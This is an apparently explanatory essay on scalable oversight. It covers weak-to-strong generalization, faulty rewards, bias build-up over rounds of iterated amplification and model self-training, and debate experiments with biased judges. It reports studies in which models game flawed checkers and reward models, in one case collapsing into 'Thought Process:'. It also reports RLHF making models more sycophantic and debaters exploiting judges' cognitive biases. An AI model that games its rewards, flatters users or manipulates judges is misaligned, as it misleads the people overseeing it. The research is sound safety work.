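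Charikar and colleagues proved a more general version for any convex set of functions, meaning one that includes every weighted average of its members. The student then improves by at least as much as it fails to fit the labels. This covers the common practice of training only the last linear layer of a network, and in their experiments the improvement closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extnds the result to the kind of loss that developers use for classification. It also relaxes the convexity requirement, which adds an error term that shrinks as the student combines more models.

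The theorem lets anyone measure improvement without knowing the correct answers, by comparing the student with its labels, but only if the student can represent the truth. Suppose the correct scores include a component of size 5 that the student can't represent, perhaps because it can't follow the statistical appendix, and the 4 in H's error lies in the same direction. The student's error is now 9 + 25 = 34, which is worse than H's 25. Its disagreement with the labels is (5 + 4)² = 81, which a developer might mistake for a huge improvement.

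### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

The student's way of grouping questions also affects what it copies. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) used a crude supervisor to label film reviews. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative for the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. This rule would label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive.

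A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, by giving those two words large weights and ignoring all the others. Lang and colleagues instead gave their student representations from a language model, in which sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The mislabelled "An incredible waste of two hours" then lies near the correctly labelled "a horrible waste of two hours". To reproduce the mistake, the student would probably have to get the second sentence wrong too, which would make it fit the labels less well overall.

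Their theorem turns this into two conditions. Wrongly labelled examples need enough correctly labelled neighbours, and the student has to give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. On negative reviews, where the first condition held well, the supervisor was wrong 11 percent of the time and the student at most 4 percent across five training runs. On positive reviews, where wrongly labelled examples had weaker links to correctly labelled ones, the supervisor was wrong 33 percent of the time and the student 35 percent in its worst run.

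H misread one table but read similar tables correctly, so training might remove that error. H's double counting is harder to remove because it occurs in every report whose experiments share an assumption, leaving no similar reports with correct verdicts. Amplification could supply some. If different sub-questions led the amplified system to notice the shared assumption in most such reports, training might remove the remaining mistakes too. But if the system noticed it in only two reports out of five, a student that gives similar reports the same verdict would tend to learn the error and drop the corrections.

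### Why an accurate supervisor can be a poor teacher

Choosing the most accurate supervisor, as developers naturally will, can produce a less accurate student. Suppose one reviewer has an error of (1, 7), another has an error of (3, 1), and the student can represent only the first component. The first reviewer's squared error is 50 and the second's is 10. Yet a student trained on the first reviewer's labels has a squared error of 1, while one trained on the second's has a squared error of 9, because the student can't copy the first reviewer's large error in the second component.

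Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that the size of supervisors' errors and how strongly those errors correlate do not determine how well the student will do. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the same pattern of large and small errors, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The correlations that govern how a panel votes are therefore not enough to decide whose labels to train on. Weights that make the panel itself as accurate as possible can be arbitrarily far from the best weights for the student.

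These results cover linear students, including a linear layer on top of a fixed network, but not the retraining of a whole network. No number of unlabelled questions can supply the missing information, but a small number of correct labels can. With ten supervisors, choosing the best weights leaves at most nine unknown quantities. The number of correct labels required depends on those quantities, not on the student's size.

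### Shortcuts that fail on unusual cases

Some systematic errors come from a shortcut that usually works. Cows tend to stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can learn to tell them apart by the background and then mislabel a cow in a desert. Researchers call this link between animal and background a spurious correlation. Similarly, if most of the long reports H has seen described safe models, H may treat length as a sign of safety.

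Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what a student learns from such a supervisor. Two numbers matter. One is the share of unusual cases in the data from which the supervisor learned, a. The other is the share in the data that the supervisor then labels for the student, b. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of labels, its representation of the background has nothing in common with the supervisor's, and the final test contains equal numbers of usual and unusual cases. The errors caused by the shortcut are then proportional to

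(0.5 − a)² for the supervisor and (b − a)² for the student.

If unusual cases make up 10 percent of both datasets, the supervisor's figure is 0.16 and the student's is zero. If they make up 40 percent of the supervisor's data and 10 percent of the student's, the figures are 0.01 and 0.09, so the shortcut harms the student nine times as much as the supervisor. When the usual and unusual cases are different enough, this harm outweighs all the student's gains elsewhere, and no number of extra labels will help.

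The supervisor is most reliable on the mix of cases it learned from. The student cannot represent the supervisor's shortcut, so it learns the shortcut's average effect on its own training data instead. This does no harm if the student's data has the same mix of cases as the supervisor's, and the harm grows with the square of the difference between the two mixes.

Liu and colleagues tested pairs of image models, each with a supervisor and a student, on four datasets, including one in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student improved on it more as the student's own data became more balanced. But when the supervisor had learned from the original, lopsided data, the student improved on it if the student's data were equally lopsided, and the improvement shrank as those data became more balanced.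 A developer who tried to correct H's bias by showing H more unusual reports to label could therefore reduce the benefit of training on H's labels.

Their remedy trains the student a second time, using only the examples on which it is most confident, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement less heavily:

loss = (1 − pᵠ)/q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If p is 0.001, the usual loss is about 6.9, but this loss is about 1.9 with q at 0.5. Training therefore pushes the student less toward labels it gives a very low probability, and nobody has to identify the unusual cases.

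Liu and colleagues applied the remedy in the two situations with the largest mismatch. It raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons with ordinary training on the supervisor's labels. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3 percent on a dataset of faces to 11.7 percent on one of objects and backgrounds. On the water-bird dataset, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21 percent. Part of the gain with a biased supervisor came from discarding unusual cases, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's. That works when the student already has a good representation of birds. A student that knows less about unusual safety reports than usual ones would discard the reports on which H most needs correcting.

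### Rewarding answers instead of copying them

Developers can also train a model on H's approval instead of H's answers. The model writes several answers, H or a model of H's judgments scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more common. While an imitator copies only the mistakes in its data, reward training also favours any answer that H wrongly approves of, including answers H would never have written. In 2017, a simulated robot hand trained on people's ratings learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball.

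A rare flaw can spread quickly in this way. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers flatter H, and H scores these two points higher than all the others. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training then changes the odds of a flattering answer by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × score advantage)

The number β measures how strongly training optimizes for the score. At β = 1, flattering answers rise from 1 percent to about 7 percent, and at β = 3 they reach 80 percent. A student that only imitated the original answers would still flatter H in 1 percent of its answers.

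In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this rule to explain why models often become more sycophantic, or readier to endorse a user's false beliefs, after training on human ratings. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and produced 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, agreement scored higher on average than correction. When they picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Selecting for high scores therefore spread the raters' bias where it outweighed their preference for accuracy, and corrected the model elsewhere.

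They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a question also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the misconception will prefer answers that confirm it. H does both jobs in many versions of amplification.

Random errors in the rewards are much less dangerous. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models them with a single number:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers approved) − (share of right answers rejected)

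The theory predicts that a model learns more slowly but still in the right direction when J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a test in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 percent, compared with 76 percent under correct rewards. Other models are more fragile, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30 percent. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found similar tolerance in programming tasks, but its controlled tests did not include persistent blind spots, the kind of error H makes.

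*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because it studies a different kind of error, replacing correct reference answers with mistakes that the model itself tends to make. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

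Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced systematic errors into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up nearly as accurate as with a correct checker. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and one model switched to Chinese.

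Wrongful approval did more damage. When the checker approved any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but still did most of the sums correctly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64 percent. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 86 percent under a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common each habit was at the start and whether it accompanied correct answers. A common habit that accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse, while a rare one tends to die out before it spreads.

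In another comparison, a checker that forgave small errors in only one direction produced worse models than one that forgave them in both, even though it wrongly approved fewer answers at the start. This was apparently because it pushed the models steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. A reviewer who is lenient only towards optimistic safety reports could similarly do more harm than one who makes twice as many mistakes, but in both directions.

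Models learn to exploit such weaknesses in real judges too. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that approved answers with a standard opening. The model trained on its approvals ended up producing little more than "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of cases. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But when incomplete tests wrongly approved some of one model's computer programs, this inflated the model's rewards but did not lower its accuracy on better tests, because it did not learn to exploit the gaps. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, and of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

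In the experiment with empty answers, researchers tried to repair the judge by searching its own likely outputs for words that would fool it, then retraining it on what they found. This prevented all eight collapses caused by wrongful approval across two datasets, but a new search still found tricks that worked on the repaired judges between 9 and 31 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues suggest penalizing agreement with a false belief just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

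Egashira and colleagues tried alternating the faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to rescue the models that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct sums. Developers could do the same for the parts of a safety report that someone can verify, such as whether the figures in the summary match the appendices, but they have no correct checker for whether a new model is scheming.

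## What happens to a bias over many rounds of training

A single round of training may shrink a bias slightly or enlarge it slightly. Iterated amplification repeats the round, so a small change can become a large one after ten rounds. The following formula is only an illustration, but it covers the main possibilities:

next bias = λ × current bias + c

Bias might be measured as the number of points by which an assistant underestimates risk. Each new assistant's bias is λ times the previous assistant's bias, plus c, the bias that each round adds. Suppose c is 2 and the first assistant has no bias. If λ is 0.5, the bias rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 over four rounds and approaches 4. If λ is 1, it grows by 2 every round. If λ is 1.2, it grows exponentially and passes 50 in the tenth round. Whenever λ is between 0 and 1, the bias approaches c/(1 − λ) regardless of where it started. With λ at 0.5,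 a starting bias of 20 would also fall towards 4.

The value of λ depends on how much of the assistants' bias H passes on and how much of that the student learns in training. H passes on more when the verdict relies heavily on the assistants' replies, and less when H often notices that they lean one way. If H catches a third of the bias and the student reproduces three-quarters of the rest, λ is 0.5. It can exceed 1 if training rewards the bias, or if H mistakes a dozen replies with the same lean for independent confirmation. The constant c comes from H's choice of sub-questions, H's way of combining the answers, and any bias in the base model, the general-purpose model from which developers train the assistant.

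A final bias of 4 can be larger than H's own bias or equal to it. If H adds 2 points of bias to half of the assistants' bias each round, the final bias is twice what H adds. If the verdict is instead an average of H's view and the assistants' view, and H's own bias is 4, H's half of the average contributes 2 points. So c is again 2, but the final bias equals H's own.

### How failure rates grow

Random failures can build up too. If each verdict depends on ten independent sub-answers, every round multiplies a small failure rate by almost ten. A rate of one in a million becomes about 10 percent after five rounds and 63 percent after six. The three-agent vote can bring the rate down again, but with some loss of ability.

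Christiano worked out when this trade is worthwhile. Let each round of delegation add Δ′ to the system's ability and multiply its failure rate by R′. Let each round of voting subtract Δ from its ability and divide its failure rate by R. The system can then gain ability without losing reliability if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The left side is the ability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the ability lost for each unit of reliability regained. Suppose each round of delegation adds 1 unit of ability and multiplies failures by 10, while each round of voting removes half a unit of ability. If voting divides failures by 100, one round of voting offsets the added failures from two rounds of delegation, for a net gain of 1.5 units of ability. If voting only halves failures, offsetting one round of delegation takes more than three rounds of voting, which remove about 1.7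 units of ability when delegation added only 1.

Even if voting works as well as it can, a system with ten sub-answers per verdict gets more reliable each round only if its failure rate starts below about 3.5 percent. Above that, delegation adds failures faster than voting removes them. Christiano added that the reliability of the human and of the training method limits how low the failure rate can go.

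The condition doesn't help with a bias that every copy shares. If all ten copies fail on the same occasions, the verdict fails as often as one copy does, so delegation doesn't multiply the failure rate and voting doesn't reduce it. R is then 1 and log R is 0, so sacrificing ability doesn't improve reliability.

### Chains of learners with the same starting beliefs

Cognitive scientists have studied a similar loop in people, called iterated learning. One person learns something, perhaps an invented language, from examples and then produces the examples from which the next person learns. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyzed chains in which every learner follows Bayes' rule and starts with the same prior, the set of probabilities they give to the possible answers before seeing any data. Each learner updates on the data, picks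 an answer at random in proportion to its updated probability, and generates data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of each answer converges to its prior probability, whatever data the chain began with.

Suppose A means that the new model is safe and B means that it isn't, and every assistant starts with a 70 percent probability of A. Each assistant reads one remark by its predecessor, which matches the predecessor's view 80 percent of the time. After a favourable remark the reader gives A a probability of 90 percent, and after an unfavourable one 37 percent. If the first assistant holds B, the chance that the next one holds A is

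0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.48

The chance rises to 63 percent after two rounds, 68 percent after three, and 70 percent in the long run. If the first assistant holds A instead, the chance falls to 80 percent, then 73 percent, and again ends at 70 percent. The chain therefore corrects views that are more extreme than the prior, but this result is unrelated to whether the model is safe. The numbers follow the same formula as before, with λ ≈ 0.32 and c ≈ 0.48.

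Clearer remarks slow the process but don't change where it ends. If a remark matches its author's view 95 percent of the time, λ rises to 0.78, and the chain that started at B takes eighteen rounds instead of four to come within one percentage point of 70 percent.

The result changes if each learner adopts whichever answer is more probable. When remarks are 80 percent reliable, every learner accepts the remark, and in the long run half of them hold A. When remarks are only 65 percent reliable, the prior outweighs any single remark, so every learner holds A. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome for such learners depends on both their prior and how much information they pass on. A developer whose assistants always give their single most likely answer might therefore turn a 70 percent leaning toward an answer into assistants that give it every time.

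### When the learners differ

Copies of H have the same prior, but a team of overseers who take turns would have different ones. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (*When extremists win*, 2018) simulated chains in which each learner saw ten sentences of an invented language and wrote ten for the next. Half the learners expected 67 percent of sentences to follow a grammatical rule but changed their minds easily. The others expected 9 percent and were hard to persuade. The average expectation was 38 percent, but the chains settled at 27 percent, because the flexible learners adapted to the stubborn ones much more than the stubborn ones adapted to them.

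A few extreme learners can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95 percent of learners had no leaning and 5 percent were almost certain that the rule always applied. The population ended up following the rule almost 80 percent of the time, although on average its learners had expected the rule to apply only about 52 percent of the time. When learners always chose the most probable answer, the population followed the rule almost all the time within a hundred rounds. If one overseer in twenty is sure that new models are safe, that overseer might do more damage in a chain than in a vote, where the other nineteen could outvote them.

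Navarro and colleagues also simulated a jury that makes the same mistake H makes with the ten experiments. Twelve jurors write their votes on a pad, and each can read the previous vote from the dents in the paper. They all saw the same trial and give the plaintiff's case a probability of 60 percent, but each treats the previous vote as new evidence that is 90 percent reliable. By the twelfth juror, the chance of a vote for the plaintiff is about 67 percent. The most likely result is a unanimous jury, which an outsider might take as strong confirmation.

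### People who see one another's answers

In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) tested whether biases build up among real people. They showed 2,400 online participants pictures of 100 blue and green dots for one second and asked which colour was more common. Everyone earned a bonus for correct answers. Some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, which gave them a reason to hope for that colour but not to report it. Participants answered in eight waves of eight people. In the social networks, each wave saw how the previous wave had answered.

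Participants with a favoured colour chose it 56.2 percent of the time when working alone and 61.8 percent in networks. An unbiased person would have chosen it half the time. But accuracy also rose, from 60.8 to 64.6 percent, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the network was helping.

Their model of the process explains how both can rise together. If k of the n people in the previous wave answered green, the log-odds that a participant answers green are

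α(k − n/2) + γ + β

Here α is the weight a participant gives to other people's answers, γ is the evidence from the dots, and β is the participant's bias. Evidence and bias enter the formula in the same way. Each affects the answers in one wave, which then affect the answers in the next, so the network strengthens both.

Hardy and colleagues then tried a remedy called resampling. They estimated each participant's bias from the pattern of their answers, and gave more weight to answers that were rarer in a network than they would be in the whole population. The next wave might read that six of eight people had chosen green, instead of seven. The method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers.

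They tested it on 2,464 people, in networks where everyone had the same favoured colour:

| | Chose favoured colour | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary network | 56.7% | 63.0% |
| Network with resampling | 54.5% | 62.1% |

Resampling removed most of the added bias, and the small drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, with 960 people, the most biased participants' answers were the most likely to reach the next wave. This raised the share who chose their favoured colour from 52.7 to 57.6 percent. Resampling lowered it to 54.0 percent, again without a significant loss of accuracy.

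In the second and third experiments, half of the networks favoured green and half favoured blue, so the population was roughly balanced. If every participant had favoured green, a representative sample would have favoured green too. Resampling could help a varied team of overseers, but it has no balanced population to draw on when the overseers are all copies of H.

### Language models that learn from their own output

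In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied iterated learning to language models. They compared an idealised chain of learners, who each pick the most probable answer, to an algorithm that climbs steadily to a peak, and proved that the chain eventually settles on an answer at a peak of the prior. Short, unreliable messages can move a chain off the peak again, as in the example with remarks that are 80 percent reliable.

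In one experiment, a model read twenty acronyms, wrote twenty more, and used those as its examples in the next round. Models tend to favour common words. When four of the first twenty acronyms were common words, about 94 percent of the acronyms were common words by the end. When only two were, the final share was 44 percent. A filter that passed on only unusual acronyms kept the share between 22 and 50 percent.

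This kind of drift doesn't require any training. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how many heads to expect in another hundred. They used its answer to generate ten new flips and repeated the process for twelve rounds. Each chain of rounds began with a coin that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time, but most estimates drifted towards 0 or 100 percent. Zhu and Griffiths interpret the final distribution as the model's prior, which looked much like the one earlier researchers had found in people. An assistant that repeatedly summarised how often a safeguard fails might similarly drift towards "never" or "always".

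Models can also come to overrate their own work. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 revised their own answers for up to ten rounds, using their own feedback. Their estimates of the improvement rose much faster than the actual quality.

When developers train models on their own output, rare words and patterns gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied what disappears first. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the next model on them. The share of regular verb forms in English rose from 62 to 87 percent, compared with 61 percent in human writing. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third round, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish.

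Remedies for model collapse don't necessarily prevent bias from growing. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found that GPT-2 leaned further to the political right with each round of training on its own text. The lean kept growing even when they reduced the collapse, and different sets of neurons were responsible for the two effects.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The researchers trained models on examples of one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or a superstitious belief in luck. Each model then wrote text, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on it. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth round or later.

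The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models learned from free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When they learned from chat replies, growth was rare and fragile. The belief in luck grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but faded when they started with 26. Ten repeat runs from the same starting model all failed to reproduce the growth. With more data, traits could last for twenty rounds without growing. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, and one model with the belief in luck eventually wrote little but emojis.

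Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained models to favour replies from the latest model over replies from the original one. When each round continued from the previous model, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. The models' sentences became much shorter, but their replies remained fairly coherent, so a developer would find this growth harder to notice.

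### What each round carries forward

The results are easier to reconcile once the experiments are compared by where the tendency came from and where each round began:

| Experiment | Source of the tendency | Starting point of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, own text | Base model | Same base model | Grew |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | Added examples | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 trials |
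| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Added examples | Previous model | Grew reliably |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Added examples | Original model | Mostly did not grow |

Guo and colleagues restarted from the base model every round, as Roe and colleagues did with documents. But Guo's base model already tended towards regular forms, so each restart reintroduced that tendency, and c in the formula was above zero. Roe's original models did not have the added traits to the same degree, so only the text could carry a trait forward. Copying was imperfect and little or nothing renewed the trait, so nothing steadily strengthened it.

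In continual preference training, each round started from the previous round's model and pushed it further from the original. This resembles the case where λ is 1 and c is positive. Roe and colleagues tested part of this explanation by restarting from the original model, which removed nearly all of the growth. But their training sets were small, and they used only twelve test questions per trait. Neither study compared a built-in tendency with an added one in the same experiment.

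Ren and colleagues also found a bias that kept growing over rounds of preference training. Another model judged which of Llama-2-7B's replies were most helpful, and the replies became longer and longer. Because the researchers already knew about this bias, they could slow its growth by telling the judge to prefer concise answers. This didn't make the replies less helpful, but a stricter instruction did.

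If developers restart from a base model each round, a bias peculiar to H should fade once H stops supplying it. But restarting would bring back any bias the base model had picked up from human writing.

### When a person judges afresh in every round

H usually does return in each round, which adds new judgments to the loop. Suppose a share w of the training labels come from H, whose bias is 4, and the rest come from the current assistant, whose bias drifts upwards by 1 point per round. As an illustration,

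next bias = w × 4 + (1 − w) × (current bias + 1)

If H supplies no labels, the bias grows forever. It settles at 13 if H supplies a tenth of the labels, at 7 if H supplies a quarter, and at 5 if H supplies half. Even if H supplies every label, the bias stays at 4. If the assistant had overcome the bias and stopped drifting, H's labels would gradually bring it back up to 4. Correct labels work better than H's, and the bias settles at 3 if they make up a quarter of the total.

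An independent check can slow drift without stopping it. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score the passages on tasks such as answering questions about them, and kept the best 70 percent. Over ten rounds, the share of English verb forms that were regular rose from 62 percent to 71 percent with the filter and to 87 percent without it. The filter also preserved the link between sentence structure and meaning, while discarding 30 percent of passages at random did not.

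A check removes only the errors it tests for. Ren and colleagues asked models to work out which objects turned on a light, after planting a hint that a screen should be off. With GPT-3.5, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples when there was no check, 7.0 when the model checked its own rules, and 7.7 when an outside program checked them. But the rules included the planted belief in 70 percent of runs without a check and 80 percent with the outside program. The program's check didn't rule out the belief because the examples fitted both rules that required the screen to be off and rules that didn't.

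New evidence can correct a bias more than a new opinion can. Navarro and colleagues point to earlier work in which learners talked about real events, and the chain ended closer to what the evidence supported. In the example with the 70 percent prior, if each assistant also makes one direct observation that is 80 percent reliable, the assistants judge the model safe about 82 percent of the time when it is safe and 50 percent of the time when it isn't, compared with 70 percent in both cases without those observations. The prior still strongly influences the result because every assistant applies it again.

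H's judgment is fresh only if H forms it before reading the assistants' answers. Otherwise H is in the same position as the participants who saw the previous wave's choices. H′, the model trained to stand in for H, would keep reproducing the biases in H's old records even after H changed their mind.

Perhaps no observation could correct a value-level error. For example, new accident records in every round would not change how much weight a reviewer gives to rare accidents.

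## Whether debate exposes or exploits a judge's biases

A bias can persist in a chain of assistants because nobody has a reason to look for it, but debate gives one participant that reason. In the safety report example, the debater arguing against release would gain a lot by pointing out that all ten experiments share an assumption.

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, because any lie gives the opponent an easy way to win. They called the claim empirical, since it could be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

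A debate corrects H only if the opponent finds the flaw in H's reasoning and H recognises it as a flaw. Suppose the opponent spots the double counting in 90 percent of debates, and H accepts the correction in 30 percent of those. The debate removes the error 27 percent of the time, and an opponent that always spotted it would raise that only to 30 percent. Better AI models can find more flaws, but H's bias affects whether H accepts the corrections.

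Debate can fail because the debater with the right answer argues poorly or because the judge reasons badly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) studied debates about a story that the debaters could read but the human judges could not. It traced most wrong verdicts to poor arguments by the debater with the right answer, who usually chose weak quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined twelve debates on logic problems that an AI judge had got wrong. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw.

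The first debate experiment suggests that lies can succeed when the opponent has no way to show the flaw in them. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit was in an image, taking turns to reveal six pixels in total to a simple AI judge. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. With debate, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have a line.

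### Why the experiments need people

A human judge can have the same effect as that rule by refusing to accept a certain kind of argument. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. If one debater opens with a falsehood that H already believes, perhaps nothing the other says will change H's mind. A debate also follows only one line of argument, so the reply may depend on a premise that H rejects but neither debater has a reason to defend, because both accept it.

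In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell compared two kinds of biased judge. One adjusts when somebody reveals the bias, so debates before that judge could end up unbiased. The other welcomes statements that reinforce the bias and rejects arguments against it, so debates could make the bias worse. They guessed that debate corrects judges above some threshold of ability and does harm below it. They stressed that this was only an intuition and that the threshold might vary widely between questions. Whether people are above it depends on human psychology, so Irving and Askell called for experiments on people.

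In one of their own informal trials, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who chose the liar because he or she had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have cleared this up but didn't know what the judge was thinking, so in the next debate they let the judge ask questions. Even a debater who understands the subject perfectly may need to find out what the judge believes.

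They also suggested a test for a bias about values. In an earlier study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to job advertisements, and the chance of a reply depended on whether the name sounded white or African American. In a debate version, the debaters would argue over whether to call the applicant back. A debater who argued against an applicant because of the name might sound obviously racist, which could put some judges off. Researchers wouldn't need to know which applicants were best, since most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. However, the judges would know they were in an experiment, unlike the employers in the original study.

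Irving and Askell added that such experiments need debaters who are good at winning. If the liars are unpractised, the honest debaters may win only because nobody has found the best lie.

### Judges with strong beliefs about Covid-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on judges chosen for their beliefs. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 who held mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The correct answers came from a set of claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

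Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, took part in three rounds of discussion, and answered again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and cited sources, and the judge could question either one. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one copy argued for a single answer, which was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
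|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate raised both groups' accuracy equally, by about 7 points. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The sceptics' 4.7-point gap was not statistically significant according to the paper's text (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

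The sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before any discussion, so their general distrust did not make them wrong about most of the specific claims. This makes the experiment a weaker test of bias than its selection of judges suggests.

The judges' confidence gives a better idea of which errors debate can correct:

| Confidence before the debate | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy afterwards |
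|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 11.8% | 61.5% | 76.7% |
| 40–70 | 20.2% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 70–100 | 13.1% | 33.3% | 70.7% |

These figures also determine how accurate each group was at the start. If a is the share of answers that were right before the debate, h is the share of those that judges abandoned, and c is the share of wrong answers that they corrected, then

accuracy afterwards = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

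Solving for a gives a starting accuracy of about 57 percent for the least confident judges, 56 percent for the middle group and 70 percent for the most confident. Debate therefore raised accuracy by about 20 points among the least confident, a small group, but by only about 1 point among the most confident. H has never had a reason to doubt the habit of counting related experiments separately, so H may well be in the most confident group.

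Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o personas based on each human judge's age, education, politics and Covid beliefs. After debate, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time if the debaters knew the judge's persona, and 77.3 percent if they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8 percent, about the same as the human judges' 70.1 percent.

The personas did not make GPT-4o judge like the people it was imitating. After debate, GPT-4o agreed with the person on 66.1 percent of claims when given a persona and 67.9 percent without one. Two judges with the accuracies above would agree about 61 percent of the time if their errors were independent. A test on such personas would therefore provide little evidence about whether debate corrects H.

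### Rhetoric aimed at a known bias

The debaters in that experiment used the same model and had similar instructions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when only one side uses a style designed to exploit a bias. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about a detective story without reading the story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned a bonus for choosing the culprit.

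The 68 debates were based on four stories. In 64 of them, one side used one of four styles: writing at greater length, using technical jargon, including logical fallacies, or arranging its argument to exploit anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. This side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. The remaining four debates had no special style and served as a baseline.

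On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Participants chose the first speaker 67 percent of the time when that speaker used the style, and 50 percent of the time when the opponent did. The reported shift is half of this difference. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 points for length, but none was statistically significant, because each used data from a fraction of the participants.

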